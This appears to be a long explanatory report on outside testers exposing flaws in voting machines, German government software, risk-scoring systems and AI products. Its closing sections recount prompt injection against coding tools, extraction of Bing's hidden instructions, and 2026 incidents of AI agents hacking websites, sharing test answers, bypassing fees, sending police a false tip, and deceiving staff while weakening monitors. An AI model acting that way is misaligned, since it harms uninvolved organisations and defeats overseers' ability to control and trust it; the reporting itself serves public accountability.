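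Some parts were never examined, such as the small programs used in Hursti's first attack. Nobody appears to have checked the Nedap for radio leaks before the campaigners did. Even a thorough examination would have covered only sample machines. German election officials relied on the maker's declaration that the machines in polling stations were identical to the sample.

These gaps could last for years because outsiders could not tell how carefully the machines had been examined. American laboratories did not publish the analyses behind their certificates, and the German ministry withheld its test reports.

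Certifiers could have corrected most of this without uninvited testers. When California and Ohio hired testers to attack their machines and gave them the code, they found serious flaws too. What the testers looked for mattered more than who paid them. But officials tended to commission such work after an outsider had embarrassed them. Maryland and Ohio acted after the Johns Hopkins study, and California's 2006 review followed Hursti's demonstration.

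Published studies probably make voting machines look worse than they are, since a team that finds nothing has little to publish. They also cannot show what share of certified machines had serious flaws. Princeton CITP (2006) explained that the Princeton group studied a Diebold machine because it was the one available, so the group did not pick Diebold as an easy target. Diebold's two AccuVote touchscreen models were widely used, serving counties with more than 10% of registered American voters in November 2006.

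### Whether laboratory attacks are realistic

Makers and election officials often replied that laboratory tests don't reflect conditions at a polling place. Paul DeGregorio, chairman of the US Election Assistance Commission, wrote in October 2006 that academics experimenting "in the sterile environment of a laboratory" with unlimited time and resources proved nothing. He also feared that the publicity would keep people from voting. Rubin (2006), in *A response to EAC Chairman op-ed*, took the criticism as aimed mainly at Felten. According to Princeton CITP's *Vendor misinformation in the e-voting world*, a Diebold representative later told a hearing that election staff guard the equipment and passwords and that officials reconcile the counts afterwards.

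DeGregorio confuses the time needed to find a flaw with the time needed to use it. Researchers may need months to work out an attack, but a criminal who had bought a machine could spend months on it too, and the Princeton program took about a minute to install. According to Freedom to Tinker, a blog from the Princeton group, every election worker its author had asked had spent longer than that alone with a machine. Polling places are short of staff, so almost any competent adult who volunteers gets the job. In some places, poll workers took the machines home the night before an election.

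Princeton CITP's *Refuting Diebold's Response* answered the company point by point. Diebold said that the researchers had ignored its seals and security tape, but they had discussed both at length, using a study of the May 2006 primary in Cuyahoga County, Ohio, where more than 15% of polling places reported a problem with seals. If officials stop using any machine with a broken seal, a vandal can put machines out of action by cutting seals, but if they keep using those machines, the seals give no protection.

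Diebold also said that a virus could not spread because nobody connected the machines to a network. The Princeton virus needed only memory cards to spread, and Princeton CITP's *Networking Diebold Voting Machines* quoted the company's manual on how to network the machines. The company complained, as it had in 2003, that the tested software was out of date. The researchers replied that it was the newest version they could get and that Diebold had called it secure at the time, and they invited the company to let them test a newer one.

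The objection carries more weight against large-scale fraud. The German interior ministry argued that an attacker would have to learn how each town stored its machines and get past each town's precautions. That would be hard for an outsider attacking Nedap machines one at a time, though easier in some towns than others. Rotterdam, for example, kept about 400 in an old building without an alarm. Local precautions would not stop a dishonest programmer at the manufacturer or a virus like the Princeton one. The objection also does not apply to internet voting, since the systems that researchers examined in Washington and New South Wales were already online.

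### Possible tampering and actual tampering

None of these studies found that anyone had rigged a real election. The German court saw no sign that the machines had malfunctioned or that anyone had manipulated them, and it let the 2005 result stand. *User Research of a Voting Machine* supplies some evidence that ordinary Nedap machines counted correctly. In its test, 566 people used the machine just after voting in a Dutch national election, and it recorded every choice as they had entered it. The test could not show what a doctored machine would do, which was the campaigners' complaint.

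The lack of evidence is less reassuring for a paperless machine than for a paper ballot. The Princeton program changed the votes, the backup copy and the logs together, so an investigator comparing them would see nothing wrong. One of the German complainants argued that he should not have to prove that the machines had changed the result, because they left no way to prove it. The court still refused to order a new vote. It gave more weight to keeping an elected parliament than to a possible error, and noted that the law had been unclear when the machines were used.

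If voters check a paper record of their votes, officials can verify the electronic totals by comparing them with only a random sample of those records. Feldman and colleagues recommended this as the only practical safeguard at the time against the vote-stealing they had demonstrated. They admitted that it fails if voters don't look at the paper or officials never count it, and that it cannot stop someone from disabling machines on election day.

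### What officials did

Officials withdrew a system most readily when they had an easy alternative. Washington had not yet used its internet voting system in a real election and could drop it by keeping its old arrangements. Dutch voters choose one candidate per election, which makes hand counting simple. German federal elections stayed on paper after the 2009 ruling, and the court noted that preliminary results had usually come within hours without machines. American officials more often kept their machines and changed the procedures for using them, perhaps because an American ballot can contain dozens of contests and the counties had only recently bought the machines.

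New South Wales kept using iVote after the 2015 study. It stopped after the system failed during the 2021 local elections, leaving some people unable to vote and leading a court to void three results. Swiss Post rebuilt its system, published the new code, and returned to limited trials in 2023.

Maryland adopted many of RABA's recommendations after the 2003 study but kept its paperless machines. Maryland and Georgia were both still using the machines statewide in November 2006, two months after the Princeton demonstration. Maryland did not switch to paper ballots statewide until 2016.

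## What outside testers found in government software

The kind of bad publicity that moved Microsoft to act puts less pressure on a government agency, because people who distrust a company's product can usually buy another but cannot choose a different police force or benefits office. Outsiders also have trouble getting the software, since the state does not sell it to them. They have mostly relied on leaks, second-hand equipment and freedom-of-information requests.

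### The Btx demonstration

In 1983 West Germany's post office, the Deutsche Bundespost, launched Bildschirmtext (Btx), an online service for messages, shopping and banking. Anyone who ran a page on it could charge up to DM 9.99 a visit, and the system billed the visitor automatically.

One night in November 1984, two members of the Chaos Computer Club logged in with a Hamburg savings bank's identifier and password and ran a program that repeatedly called up the club's page. *40 years ago* (Borchers) reports that the bank was charged DM 9.97 for each of 13,504 visits, a total of DM 134,634.88. Two weeks later, von Randow (1984) reported in the newspaper Die Zeit that the club had returned the money.

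The club had first written to the post office and data protection authorities in October, warning that senders could alter Btx messages after delivery and offering to demonstrate an "electronic bank robbery" by appointment. Wau Holland repeated the criticism at a data protection conference in early November. The post office did nothing until the club took the money. The post office then admitted a shortcoming in the software, according to a Financial Times report reproduced on the Chaos CD.

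The two sides never agreed on what the shortcoming was. Steffen Wernéry of the club said that an overflowing page had given away the bank's details. Erik Danke, the technical manager of Btx, said someone must have leaked them. They still disagreed in 2014, and nobody could settle the matter because IBM, which supplied the system, had lost the source code. If Danke was right, the club had shown only that a stolen password works. The club's press release also asked who would bear the loss if the post office accepted no liability, which was a fair question whichever man was right.

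The club did not get the ban it wanted on financial transactions over Btx, but the service's reputation suffered for years. No German law against hacking applied to the stunt in 1984. Denker describes in *Does Hacktivism Matter?* how such laws followed soon afterwards.

### The police trojan

Police cannot listen to an encrypted internet call by tapping the line, so German investigators began secretly installing programs on suspects' computers to record calls before they were encrypted. Investigators call this source interception, while critics call the program the *Staatstrojaner*, or state trojan.

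The Federal Constitutional Court limited the method in February 2008, when it struck down a law that let North Rhine-Westphalia's intelligence service secretly search computers. The judges reasoned that once a program is inside a computer, the hardest step in spying on the rest of its contents is done. They recognised a new fundamental right to the confidentiality and integrity of information technology systems. Ordinary wiretapping rules could cover source interception only if technical and legal safeguards ensured that it collected nothing but data from ongoing communication.

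Three years later, someone anonymously sent the Chaos Computer Club a police trojan. The club published its analysis, and the program itself, on 8 October (Chaos Computer Club, 2011). Without the source code, the club had to work out what the trojan did from the finished program, and it wrote its own control software to test it. The trojan could take screenshots of the web browser as well as record calls. It could also download and run any program, so its operator could add functions for searching the computer or planting false evidence on it. The club found no safeguard that limited the trojan to recording calls.

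The trojan was also badly secured. It did not check who was sending it commands, so a stranger could take over an infected computer. An impostor could also have sent the police false data. Officials had told the club in 2008 that they would tailor each copy to its case, but the versions the club received all used the same encryption key. The club told the federal interior ministry about its findings before publishing them, so that police could trigger the trojan's self-destruct function before suspects found out.

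Politicians reacted within days. Wolfgang Bosbach, who chaired the Bundestag's internal affairs committee, said the matter would be "a very grave incident" if the allegation was true, according to EDRi's *German police accused of using a Trojan backdoor for interceptions*. Bavaria's interior minister, Joachim Herrmann, confirmed that the software came from his state's police, according to WL Central's *Trojan analyzed by the CCC was deployed by Bavarian authorities* (2011), which cited Spiegel. A police spokeswoman said the force had removed any potentially illegal components before using it.

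The authorities and the manufacturer, DigiTask, also said that the club had examined an outdated version. The Chaos Computer Club (2011) responded on 26 October with an analysis of a newer version from 2010, which could still load any code. Its operators could also falsify the log that DigiTask had described as tamper-proof. Ole Schröder, a junior interior minister, had told parliament that officials checked each copy to ensure that it could do no more than the law allowed. The club pointed out that officials could hardly have checked this without the source code.

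Bavaria's data protection commissioner, Thomas Petri, then examined all 23 source interceptions that the state's investigators carried out from 2008 to 2011. He reported in August 2012 that a judge had authorised every one and that he had found no sign of police using microphones, cameras or keystroke loggers. In nine cases they had unlawfully copied a list of the software on the computer. Petri agreed with the club that only inspecting the source code could rule out hidden functions. His federal counterpart, Peter Schaar, did not get to inspect it, because DigiTask wanted him to sign a confidentiality agreement and pay for its help.

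In January 2011, before the club published its analysis, the regional court in Landshut ruled that Bavarian police had acted unlawfully when they took screenshots of a suspect's browser every 30 seconds, about 66,000 in all. The court reasoned that someone who is still drafting an email is not yet communicating. The case began with a complaint by the suspect's lawyer and concerned one investigation. The club's analysis went further by showing that the software itself lacked the safeguards the Constitutional Court had demanded.

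Police hacking continued under firmer legal rules. Meister disclosed in *Secret Government Document Reveals*, based on an interior ministry paper, that the Federal Criminal Police Office had bought a commercial trojan called FinFisher. In 2017 parliament wrote source interception and full secret searches into the code of criminal procedure. Civil-liberties groups and lawyers challenged the law. One of their objections, according to heise online's *Constitutional Court*, was that the law did not specify how police may get a trojan onto a device.

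The court decided partly in their favour in August 2025. *Germany limits police spyware use to serious crimes* (Paganini, 2025) quotes its ruling that police may not use source interception to investigate offences with a maximum sentence of three years or less. The judges also found fault with the rule on full searches but left it in force until parliament revises it. In October 2026 the Chaos Computer Club's *CCC warnt vor Gesetz zur Schwächung der Cybersicherheit* (2026) warned against a government bill that would let two federal police forces "hack back" against attackers.

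### Germany's electronic patient record

Since 2025, the roughly 70 million Germans with statutory health insurance have had an electronic patient record unless they object. In a November 2025 survey of 1,500 of them, 88% had not objected, but only 12% of those actively used the record. Most of the insured therefore depend on the security of a system they did not ask for and rarely use.

Researchers from the Chaos Computer Club had got into an earlier, voluntary version in August 2022. They fooled the video calls that insurers used to check identities and gained access to a test person's record. Gematik, the agency responsible for the system, told insurers to stop using video identification.

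At the Chaos Computer Club's congress in December 2024, Bianca Kastl and Martin Tschirsich showed that outsiders could open any insured person's record without that person's health card. heise online's *38C3* reports that they combined flaws in the system with careless issuing of cards, and that some of these weaknesses had been public for years. Compromising one medical practice gave access to 1,000 to 1,500 records. Gematik said that one of the attacks was "not very likely" in practice.

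In the Deutscher Bundestag's *Sicherheitsbedenken bei der elektronischen Patientenakte „ePA für alle“* (2025), the government told opposition members of parliament that gematik had already known someone could fake the presence of a card. Gematik considered abuse unlikely because the system logged every access, unauthorised access was a crime, and criminals would struggle to obtain a medical practice's identity card. Outside researchers warned gematik in August 2024. Officials then discussed the probability of an attack until December, when the researchers showed them a new way to obtain a practice's card and so proved that the attack was easier than officials had assumed.

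Gematik had also commissioned an outside review from a research institute, Fraunhofer SIT's *Abschlussbericht Sicherheitsanalyse ePA für alle*, and published it. At gematik's request, the review did not consider attackers with the resources of a foreign state because, the government said, no system built from standard hardware and software could have passed. That exclusion does not explain why the review missed what Kastl and Tschirsich found, since they had no such resources.

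heise online's *Security flaws in e-patient files* reported that the health ministry kept to its launch date of 15 January 2025. But at first, only listed practices in trial regions could open the records. Health minister Karl Lauterbach promised to solve the known problems before the national launch. Gematik tightened the issuing of cards, added checks and began monitoring for unusual access.

The record became available nationwide on 29 April. A day later gematik announced that it had closed another security hole. According to heise online's *E-patient file* (2025), Kastl, Tschirsich and Christoph Saatjohann, a professor of IT security, had bypassed one of the new safeguards, which relied on personal details that were less secret than gematik had assumed. Lauterbach said that such attack scenarios "were to be expected" in the early phase.

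The testers have had less success in getting the design changed. The government told parliament that it planned no structural changes. A year after her first talk, Kastl called the fixes patchwork, as heise online's *39C3* reports. She also complained that officials had withheld important documents, including parts of the data protection assessment, and had refused some freedom-of-information requests.

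### Second-hand devices and police cameras

American forces in Afghanistan used portable devices to record people's fingerprints, irises and faces. The Taliban reportedly captured some of these when they took power in August 2021. Members of the Chaos Computer Club bought six of the devices online to find out how well they protected their data. In December 2022, the club members and The New York Times reported that one device, bought for $68 on eBay, held the names, photographs, fingerprints and iris scans of 2,632 people, mostly from Afghanistan and Iraq. They included wanted men, people who had worked with the Americans, and people who had only been through a checkpoint.

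The data on the device was not encrypted. The Pentagon said it could not confirm the data was authentic without seeing it, and asked for the return of any such devices. A patch or recall could do little for the people whose data was stored, because they cannot change their fingerprints and do not know who bought the other devices.

In the United States, Flock Safety's cameras record the number plates of passing cars for police. Many forces share their records, so an officer in one state can look for a car in another. In 2025 the security researcher Jon Gaines published dozens of weaknesses in Flock's devices. Flock replied, much as Diebold had about its voting machines, that an attacker would need physical access to a camera and detailed knowledge of its hardware.

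In December the news site 404 Media, working with Gaines and the YouTuber Benn Jordan, reported that at least 60 Flock cameras designed to follow people were streaming to the open internet without a password. Flock blamed a misconfiguration and corrected it. A month earlier, two members of Congress had asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate the company for not requiring police to use a second login step, even though thieves had stolen passwords for at least 35 customer accounts. Flock said 97% of its police customers had turned on the second step.

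Public records got a stronger official response than the security research did. Using search logs that police had released, 404 Media showed in May 2025 that local officers were searching Flock's network on behalf of immigration authorities. Illinois law forbids sharing number-plate data for that purpose. A state audit in August found that Flock had given US Customs and Border Protection access to Illinois data. Flock paused its pilot programmes with federal agencies, and the city of Evanston ended its contract.

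### The COMPAS risk score

Automated scoring systems can treat people unfairly even when they work as their designers intended, so a critic may find no security flaw to exploit. To detect the unfairness, the critic needs to know what goes into the score and what later happened to the people scored.

COMPAS, made by the American company Northpointe, estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. It uses criminal records and a 137-item questionnaire that covers subjects such as whether a parent has been in prison, but not race. Northpointe kept the formula secret, but Florida's open-records law entitled reporters to the scores. In *Machine Bias*, Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) of ProPublica obtained the scores of defendants in Broward County and checked, for more than 7,000 of them, whether they faced new charges within two years.

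| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of non-reoffenders who had a medium or high score | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Share of reoffenders who had a low score | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Share of those with a medium or high score who reoffended | 63% | 59% |
| Share of all defendants who reoffended | 51% | 39% |

ProPublica emphasised the first two rows. Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as their white counterparts to have received a medium or high score. That July, Northpointe's researchers replied that the third row was the right test, because a judge doesn't know who will reoffend and needs a given score to mean the same thing for every defendant. On that measure, COMPAS treated the two groups about equally.

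Both sets of figures are correct, and the last row shows why. Of every 1,000 Black defendants, about 588 had a medium or high score. Of those, about 370 reoffended and 218 did not. The 218 made up 45% of the 486 Black defendants who did not reoffend. Of every 1,000 white defendants, only 348 had a medium or high score, and 142 of those did not reoffend. They made up 23% of a larger group, the 606 white defendants who did not reoffend.

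Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, and separately Chouldechova, proved that if two groups reoffend at different rates, no imperfect score can both mean the same thing for each group and make each kind of error equally often, so somebody has to decide which kind of fairness matters more. The reoffending figures count new charges rather than new crimes, so they partly reflect where police look.

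The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled in Eric Loomis's case in July 2016 that judges could keep consulting COMPAS scores as long as the scores did not decide the sentence. The court required a written warning that studies had questioned how COMPAS treated minority defendants. It did not require Northpointe to reveal the formula.

### Welfare-fraud scores in Europe

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a model built by the consultancy Accenture to pick welfare recipients for investigation. It scored about 30,000 people a year on 315 inputs, including their age, sex, command of Dutch, the length of their last relationship, and a caseworker's opinion of how persuasive they were. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, spent more than a year requesting documents. The city, which faced possible legal action if it refused, eventually handed over the model itself.

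Lighthouse and WIRED published the results in March 2023. With a copy of the model, the reporters could change one characteristic of an invented person at a time and see how the score changed. Being a woman, having children and speaking poor Dutch all raised it. The model was trained on about 12,700 earlier investigations, so it could also have reproduced the habits of the caseworkers who chose them. Rotterdam had already stopped using the model in 2021, after the city's audit office warned of bias.

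In France, the national family benefits fund scores more than 13 million households every month. Scores run from zero to one, and a high score makes an inspection more likely. La Quadrature du Net, a digital-rights group, requested the source code. The fund refused to release the current version, arguing that doing so would help cheats, but it had to hand over two older versions, which the group published in November 2023. Those versions used about 40 variables. Having a low income, being unemployed, receiving minimum-income benefits, living in a poor district and working while on a disability benefit all raised the score.

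The fund said that the model looked for overpayments, most of which were honest mistakes, and that a human inspector made every decision. People on low incomes claim the benefits with the most complicated rules, so errors may be more common among them. But inspections, and any demands for repayment, then fall mostly on the poorest households. La Quadrature's evidence came from the weights in the code and did not include how often inspections of each group found anything. In October 2024, 15 organisations asked France's highest administrative court to stop the scoring.

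Amsterdam tried to build a fairer model, Smart Check, which used 15 inputs and left out nationality and sex. The city consulted outside experts and a council of welfare recipients, who opposed the project. In early tests, the model wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch citizens, so the developers reweighted the training data, which narrowed the gap. In a live trial in 2023, the model instead wrongly flagged Dutch citizens and women more often. It also did no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. The city abandoned it that November, after spending about €500,000.

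Lighthouse, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw reported the story in June 2025. The city had given them the model and its test results, and it ran further analyses for them on data it could not release. Few agencies have been as open. However, the city decided to stop because of its own trial, before the story was published.

### What decided the outcome

In every investigation, the kind of access critics had limited what they could prove. ProPublica had scores and court records, so it could measure COMPAS's errors but could not tell which inputs caused them. The reporters in Rotterdam could, because they had the model. The Chaos Computer Club had the police trojan but no record of its use. The Landshut court and Petri's inspection established what officers had done with it.

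Findings had the most effect when they showed that an agency or its supplier had broken an existing rule. The Constitutional Court had set limits on source interception three years before the club's analysis, and Illinois already had a law on number-plate data. But no rule set a threshold that the German patient record had to meet before launch. Gematik had to consult the federal security and data protection authorities but did not need their consent, so it and the ministry could decide which risks to accept. Wisconsin's judges had no rule on which of COMPAS's error rates should be equal.

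Press attention mostly brought quick repairs. The post office admitted a fault in Btx only after the club had embarrassed it, and gematik closed a new security hole as the press reported it. Both kept the designs that critics objected to. The two Dutch cities did give up their models, but they could do so easily because caseworkers could go back to choosing cases themselves.

As with voting machines, the published cases leave out the critics who failed because they never got the code or the data. The French fund released only versions it no longer used, and DigiTask set conditions that kept the trojan's source code even from the federal official responsible for supervising the trojan's use.

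## What outside testers found in AI products

Outsiders struggled to obtain police software and benefit scores, but anyone with an account can query a chatbot. Testers of AI products have therefore worked mostly as users, entering photographs, questions or documents and recording the output.

### Measured bias

In 2018 Joy Buolamwini of MIT and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft Research, published *Gender Shades*, an audit of three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The programs came from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii, maker of Face++. Existing collections of test photographs showed mostly light-skinned people, so the researchers built their own from portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three European countries.

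The programs got between 6% and 12% of faces wrong across the whole collection. Their error rates were at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men, but ranged from 20.8% to 34.7% for darker-skinned women. Random guessing would have been wrong 50% of the time. The overall figures hid this gap because darker-skinned women made up only about a fifth of the collection.

The researchers told the companies about their findings before publishing. Microsoft said it was already working on the problem, and IBM promised a new version that would be nearly ten times as accurate for darker-skinned women. Megvii did not comment.

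Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018, adding two companies, Amazon and Kairos. They published the results in *Actionable Auditing* a year after the first audit.

| Error rate | Darker-skinned women, first audit | Darker-skinned women, second audit | All faces, second audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
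| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |

Amazon's and Kairos's programs did about as badly on darker-skinned women as the other three companies' programs had before the audit. This suggests that the three did not improve simply because the whole industry was improving. It is some of the best evidence that a public audit can change a product, although it has gaps. Nobody tested Amazon and Kairos the first time, so their starting point is unknown. The audited companies also knew what kind of photographs the researchers used and may have tuned their programs to suit. IBM's error rate fell by half, far less than the tenfold improvement it had announced from its own tests.

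Amazon objected that the researchers had used an old version of its software, and that guessing someone's gender is a different task from matching a face to a name, which is what its police customers wanted. The second point was fair, but later in 2019 the US standards agency NIST tested 189 face-matching programs and found that many produced 10 to 100 times as many false matches for Black and Asian faces as for white ones. In June 2020 IBM stopped selling general-purpose face recognition and Amazon suspended police use of its product. Both companies acted during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, so the audits were only part of the reason.

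### Hidden instructions and crash data

Companies steer a chatbot with written instructions that it receives before each conversation and users do not normally see. Microsoft launched its Bing chatbot in February 2023, and within about two days Stanford student Kevin Liu got it to reveal its instructions. The instructions gave the chatbot the code name Sydney, required it to keep that name secret, and set rules for its tone and for what it should refuse.

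Liu's screenshots alone proved little, because chatbots make things up. Marvin von Hagen, a student in Munich, then got nearly the same text by a different method, and Microsoft confirmed to The Verge that it was genuine. The company described the instructions as part of an evolving list of controls. It blocked Liu's method, but he soon found another. The instructions were fairly bland, and publishing them harmed nobody. Anthropic has published the instructions for its own Claude apps since 2024, so testers don't need to extract them.

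A hacker recovered data about a fatal crash from a Tesla. In April 2019, the car was using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, when it ran off the end of a road in Key Largo, Florida, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring Dillon Angulo. Their lawyers asked for the data the car had recorded around the crash, but Tesla said for years that it could not find the data.

The lawyers hired a hacker known as greentheonly, who had spent years studying the computers in wrecked Teslas. The Washington Post reported that he found the data within minutes on a copy of the car's Autopilot computer. The car had sent the file to Tesla soon after the crash and then marked its own copy for deletion. Tesla then located the file on its servers. Its lawyer told the court that the company had been clumsy but had not hidden anything on purpose.

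On 1 August 2025 the jury found Tesla one-third responsible and ordered it to pay about $243 million. Tesla blamed the driver, who had been reaching for his phone with a foot on the accelerator, and said it would appeal. The jurors heard much other evidence, so nobody can say how much the hacker influenced the verdict. Unlike Liu, however, he had the backing of a court that could make Tesla answer for the missing file.

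### Security and privacy

In May 2024 Microsoft announced Recall, a feature for new Windows laptops that would take a screenshot every few seconds so that users could search for anything they had seen. Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher and former Microsoft employee, got it running before its release. He found that it kept the text from those screenshots in an ordinary database, which other programs could read while the user was logged in. Alexander Hagenah published a tool that copied all the stored data.

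Microsoft responded on 7 June by making Recall optional, adding encryption and requiring users to prove their identity before opening it. A week later it pulled the feature from that month's launch, and it did not release the redesigned version widely until April 2025. Outsiders caught the flaw before the public had the product, and few other cases have turned out so well for them.

In June 2025, Ian Carroll and Sam Curry tested Olivia, a Paradox.ai chatbot that handled job applications for McDonald's. They tried to manipulate the chatbot and failed. They then logged in through a staff page with the password "123456", and a second flaw gave them access to as many as 64 million application records. McDonald's blamed Paradox, which fixed both flaws within about a day and promised to start a bug bounty. Paradox said the pair had viewed only a handful of applicants' details and that no other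 outsider had gained access.

Throughout August 2025, Johann Rehberger published flaws he had found in AI coding tools, including GitHub Copilot, Claude Code, Cursor and Devin. Unlike the McDonald's flaw, which could have occurred in any website, these flaws arise from how language models work. The tools read files, web pages and bug reports, and the model cannot reliably tell its user's instructions from instructions that someone else has hidden in that material. Testers call this kind of attack prompt injection. If the tool can also run commands or send data, a stranger who plants text where the tool will read it may be able to take over the user's computer or steal passwords.

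Rehberger reported the flaws to the tools' makers before publishing them, and their responses varied widely. Microsoft and Anthropic fixed the flaws he reported in Copilot and Claude Code, and both flaws received CVE numbers. He published the flaws in Devin after its maker had left them unfixed for more than 120 days. He said the company behind another tool, Windsurf, acknowledged his report and then stopped answering. The fixes mostly limited what a tool could do without its user's approval. The underlying weakness in the model remained, so a similar flaw can return when a company gives the tool a new ability.

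By 2026 testers were using these models to find flaws. Johnson (2026), in *Researchers use AI to find widespread software decoder flaw*, described how researchers at the security firm Hacktron used Claude and OpenAI's Codex to find a flaw in a widely used program for opening image files. By combining it with another flaw, they could take over the accounts of OpenAI employees who logged in to the company's help forum. They then reached OpenAI's internal code and proved it by submitting a proposed change under an employee's credentials. The attack took less than 72 hours.

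The researchers found the flaw on 25 July, and OpenAI's exposure ended within days. The company paid them $6,500, which looks small for access to its code. They published a full report in September. A corrected version of the image program was available by then, but anyone who had not installed it was still at risk. The attack was not easy to carry out, and some attempts against other services succeeded only after thousands of uploads.

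Some privacy flaws take less work to find. BagheeraAltered's security newsletter *Anthropic wrote its own AI safety bill* (2026) summarises the firm Claroc's finding that anyone with the link could open a page shared by a user of Meta's Muse assistant, and that outsiders could find these links in public internet records. Claroc's team opened a sample of the pages and saw a loan application and a revenue review meant only for a chief executive. Like Carroll and Curry, they had to read strangers' documents to show how serious the problem was.

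At DEF CON 34 in the summer of 2026, several speakers presented attacks on AI products. *Humans still beat AI alone*, a conference guide by the security firm CovertSwarm, lists a talk by Simcha Kosman on taking over ChatGPT's "secure sandbox" and one by Barak Sternberg, Nevo Poran and Ron Bobrov on hijacking AI agents remotely. According to the guide, open-source models were getting less attention than the leading laboratories' products. Igor Stepansky's talk was an exception, covering flaws in the software that people use to run open-source models.

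### AI agents on other people's websites

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task by itself, for instance by browsing websites and running programs. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* calls this the most severe such case the company has found and attributes it mainly to an unreleased research model.

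In early September, outside researchers reported that thousands of agents, apparently OpenAI's, had been using an abandoned German wiki to swap answers to a timed test. According to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026), independent researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Möller gave the published data to his own AI agent, which searched the web for the odd names and phrases that the agents on the wiki reused. Within hours he was sharing new sites. He and other volunteers say they have traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, including a wiki for a high-school chemistry class. Most finds are only a few posts, and the volunteers usually cannot tell who was running the agents. Reuters' *Open AI's rogue agents used more sites than known* (2026) drew on six independent investigations to report that OpenAI's agents had used more than ten undisclosed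 sites, in ways that did not amount to hacking.

Transluce, a non-profit that studies the behaviour of AI systems, found evidence of AI agents attempting to hack public data sources. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) examined the public records of a service that checks web addresses for security threats. Agents had been using the service since at least March to get round limits on their internet access. Their tasks were ordinary searches for facts, but when they could not get the data, they tried to break into a digital library at the University of New Mexico, the website Data USA, and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare.

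None of the recorded attempts seems to have succeeded, but Cable and colleagues warned that the records were incomplete and that other attempts might have. Because the targets, methods and timing matched, they linked the Australian and Data USA attempts to the agents on the German wiki, which OpenAI had confirmed were its own. On 23 September, the day they published, Australia's prime minister announced that OpenAI agents had in fact got into several government websites, and OpenAI acknowledged its involvement.

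A week later, on 30 September, Transluce's *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) reported failed attempts against government sites in both countries. The evidence came from the records of a Portuguese web archive that the agents had used as an intermediary. On 17 June, agents sent more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education site, including one crude attempt to get past its filters. They appeared to be answering a question about school counsellors and racial bullying, taken from a public test of web research. More than 10,000 of the requests carried a label beginning with "oai", and nearly all of those matched that question.

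The evidence on Canada was weaker. In late May and early June, the archive recorded 899 requests to Library and Archives Canada for divorce records from 1905 to 1911, and 13 of them carried an attack. The methods and timing resembled those of OpenAI's agents, but Cable and colleagues did not confidently attribute the attempts to OpenAI. They found no case in these records of an agent reaching nonpublic information.

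Transluce told the Canadian government about the hacking attempts on 28 September, according to Reuters' *AI agents tried to hack Canadian government website, research firm says* (2026). The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security responded the next day in its *Statement regarding reported activity targeting Government of Canada websites* (2026). The centre said it had no indication "at this time" that anyone had compromised government systems, and that it was still assessing the reports. It added that public websites routinely receive malicious requests. It did not say who was behind the attempts. The statement does not contradict Transluce, which had also described the attempts as failures.

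Attribution warrants caution because agents often do not identify themselves. Gizmodo reported on an MIT study in which 21 of 30 agents did not disclose to users or websites that they were AI. Companies other than OpenAI could also be responsible. In Transluce's *Incident Investigations*, volunteers describe models from MiniMax and other companies trying to get past the checks on a US environmental agency's website during test runs. The volunteers did not establish that any of the models succeeded.

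### What the laboratories disclosed themselves

The companies have also reported incidents that no outsider could have found. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes Claude models exploiting a basic flaw to run commands on someone else's server, and bypassing a fee to get data. Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, submitted an invented tip about an unsolved homicide through a police force's web form. Form submissions leave no public trace, so searches like Transluce's would have missed it.

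Anthropic withheld the organisations' names, partly at their request. The police force turned out to be Philadelphia's, which had marked the tip as spam in July. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable" (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, 2026). Anthropic later confirmed that the fee case had involved a Georgia government site with public voter data (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

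OpenAI's records also covered far more than volunteers had found. By 26 September, the company had notified more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its agents, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). Volunteers had found traces at a few dozen sites at most.

But companies choose what to disclose and when. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had apparently decided not to reveal the German wiki episode, even though the researchers saw signs that its staff had noticed the agents and shut them down. Google's Gemini broke into three companies during a test in May, and *Bring On the AI Lawsuits* (Uren, 2026) notes that the public learned of it in September from The Wall Street Journal. It is hard to tell how much outside pressure has sped up disclosure. By early September, OpenAI was promising a framework for reporting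 such events, but only after the wiki episode had made the news.

In October the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, ordered OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over documents about their recent incidents. Unlike volunteers and journalists, the agency can compel answers.

### What outsiders cannot see

The agents revealed their activity by using public websites, but most of what a company does with a model stays on its own computers. On 20 October OpenAI reported that agents doing coding work inside the company had tried to deceive staff and weaken the systems that monitored them. Outsiders could not have tested for this behavior or examined the unreleased model that led the attack on Hugging Face.

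OpenAI invited outside researchers to investigate the Hugging Face attack. METR (2026), the non-profit that supplied two of them, took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI decided which dates the review would cover, and it left out earlier incidents during training, a later breach of its own systems, and its handling of the attack.

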